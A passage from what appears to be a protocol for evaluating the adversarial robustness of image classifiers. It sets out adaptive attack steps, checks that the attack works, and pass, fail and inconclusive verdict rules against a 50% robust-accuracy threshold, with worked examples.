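| Randomised systems | Average each gradient over 50 draws; an image fails if the correct label appears in fewer than 95% of 1,000 new runs |
| Scoring | An image fails if any attack finds a permitted change that causes an error |
| Threshold | 50% robust accuracy |

**Rule for adaptation**

1. Before the main attack, check 100 images for missing gradients and a rough loss. Approximate any unusable slope and average the gradient where necessary.
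2. Run the core attacks and keep the best altered image from each run.
3. If more than 5% of the surviving images show an unfinished search, double the number of steps and repeat, up to 3,200 steps.
4. Run the planted-weakness check on 512 images. The attack must find at least 95% of the planted weaknesses, and random search no more than 50%.
5. If a check still fails, spend up to 20 working days designing a stronger attack. Add every valid failure it finds to those from the core attacks.

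**Verdict**

- **Fail:** the whole 95% interval for measured robust accuracy lies below 50%. This verdict stands even if the attack did not pass every check.
- **Pass:** the whole interval lies at or above 50% and the attack passed every check. Proofs that establish the same result can replace the attack.
- **Inconclusive:** any other result. The report must state which check failed or whether the interval crossed the threshold.

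| Measured robust accuracy | 95% interval | Checks on the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 45.0% to 47.0% | One failed | Fail |
| 58% | 57.0% to 59.0% | All passed | Pass |
| 58% | 57.0% to 59.0% | Found only 70% of planted weaknesses | Inconclusive |
| 50.5% | 49.5% to 51.5% | All passed | Inconclusive |
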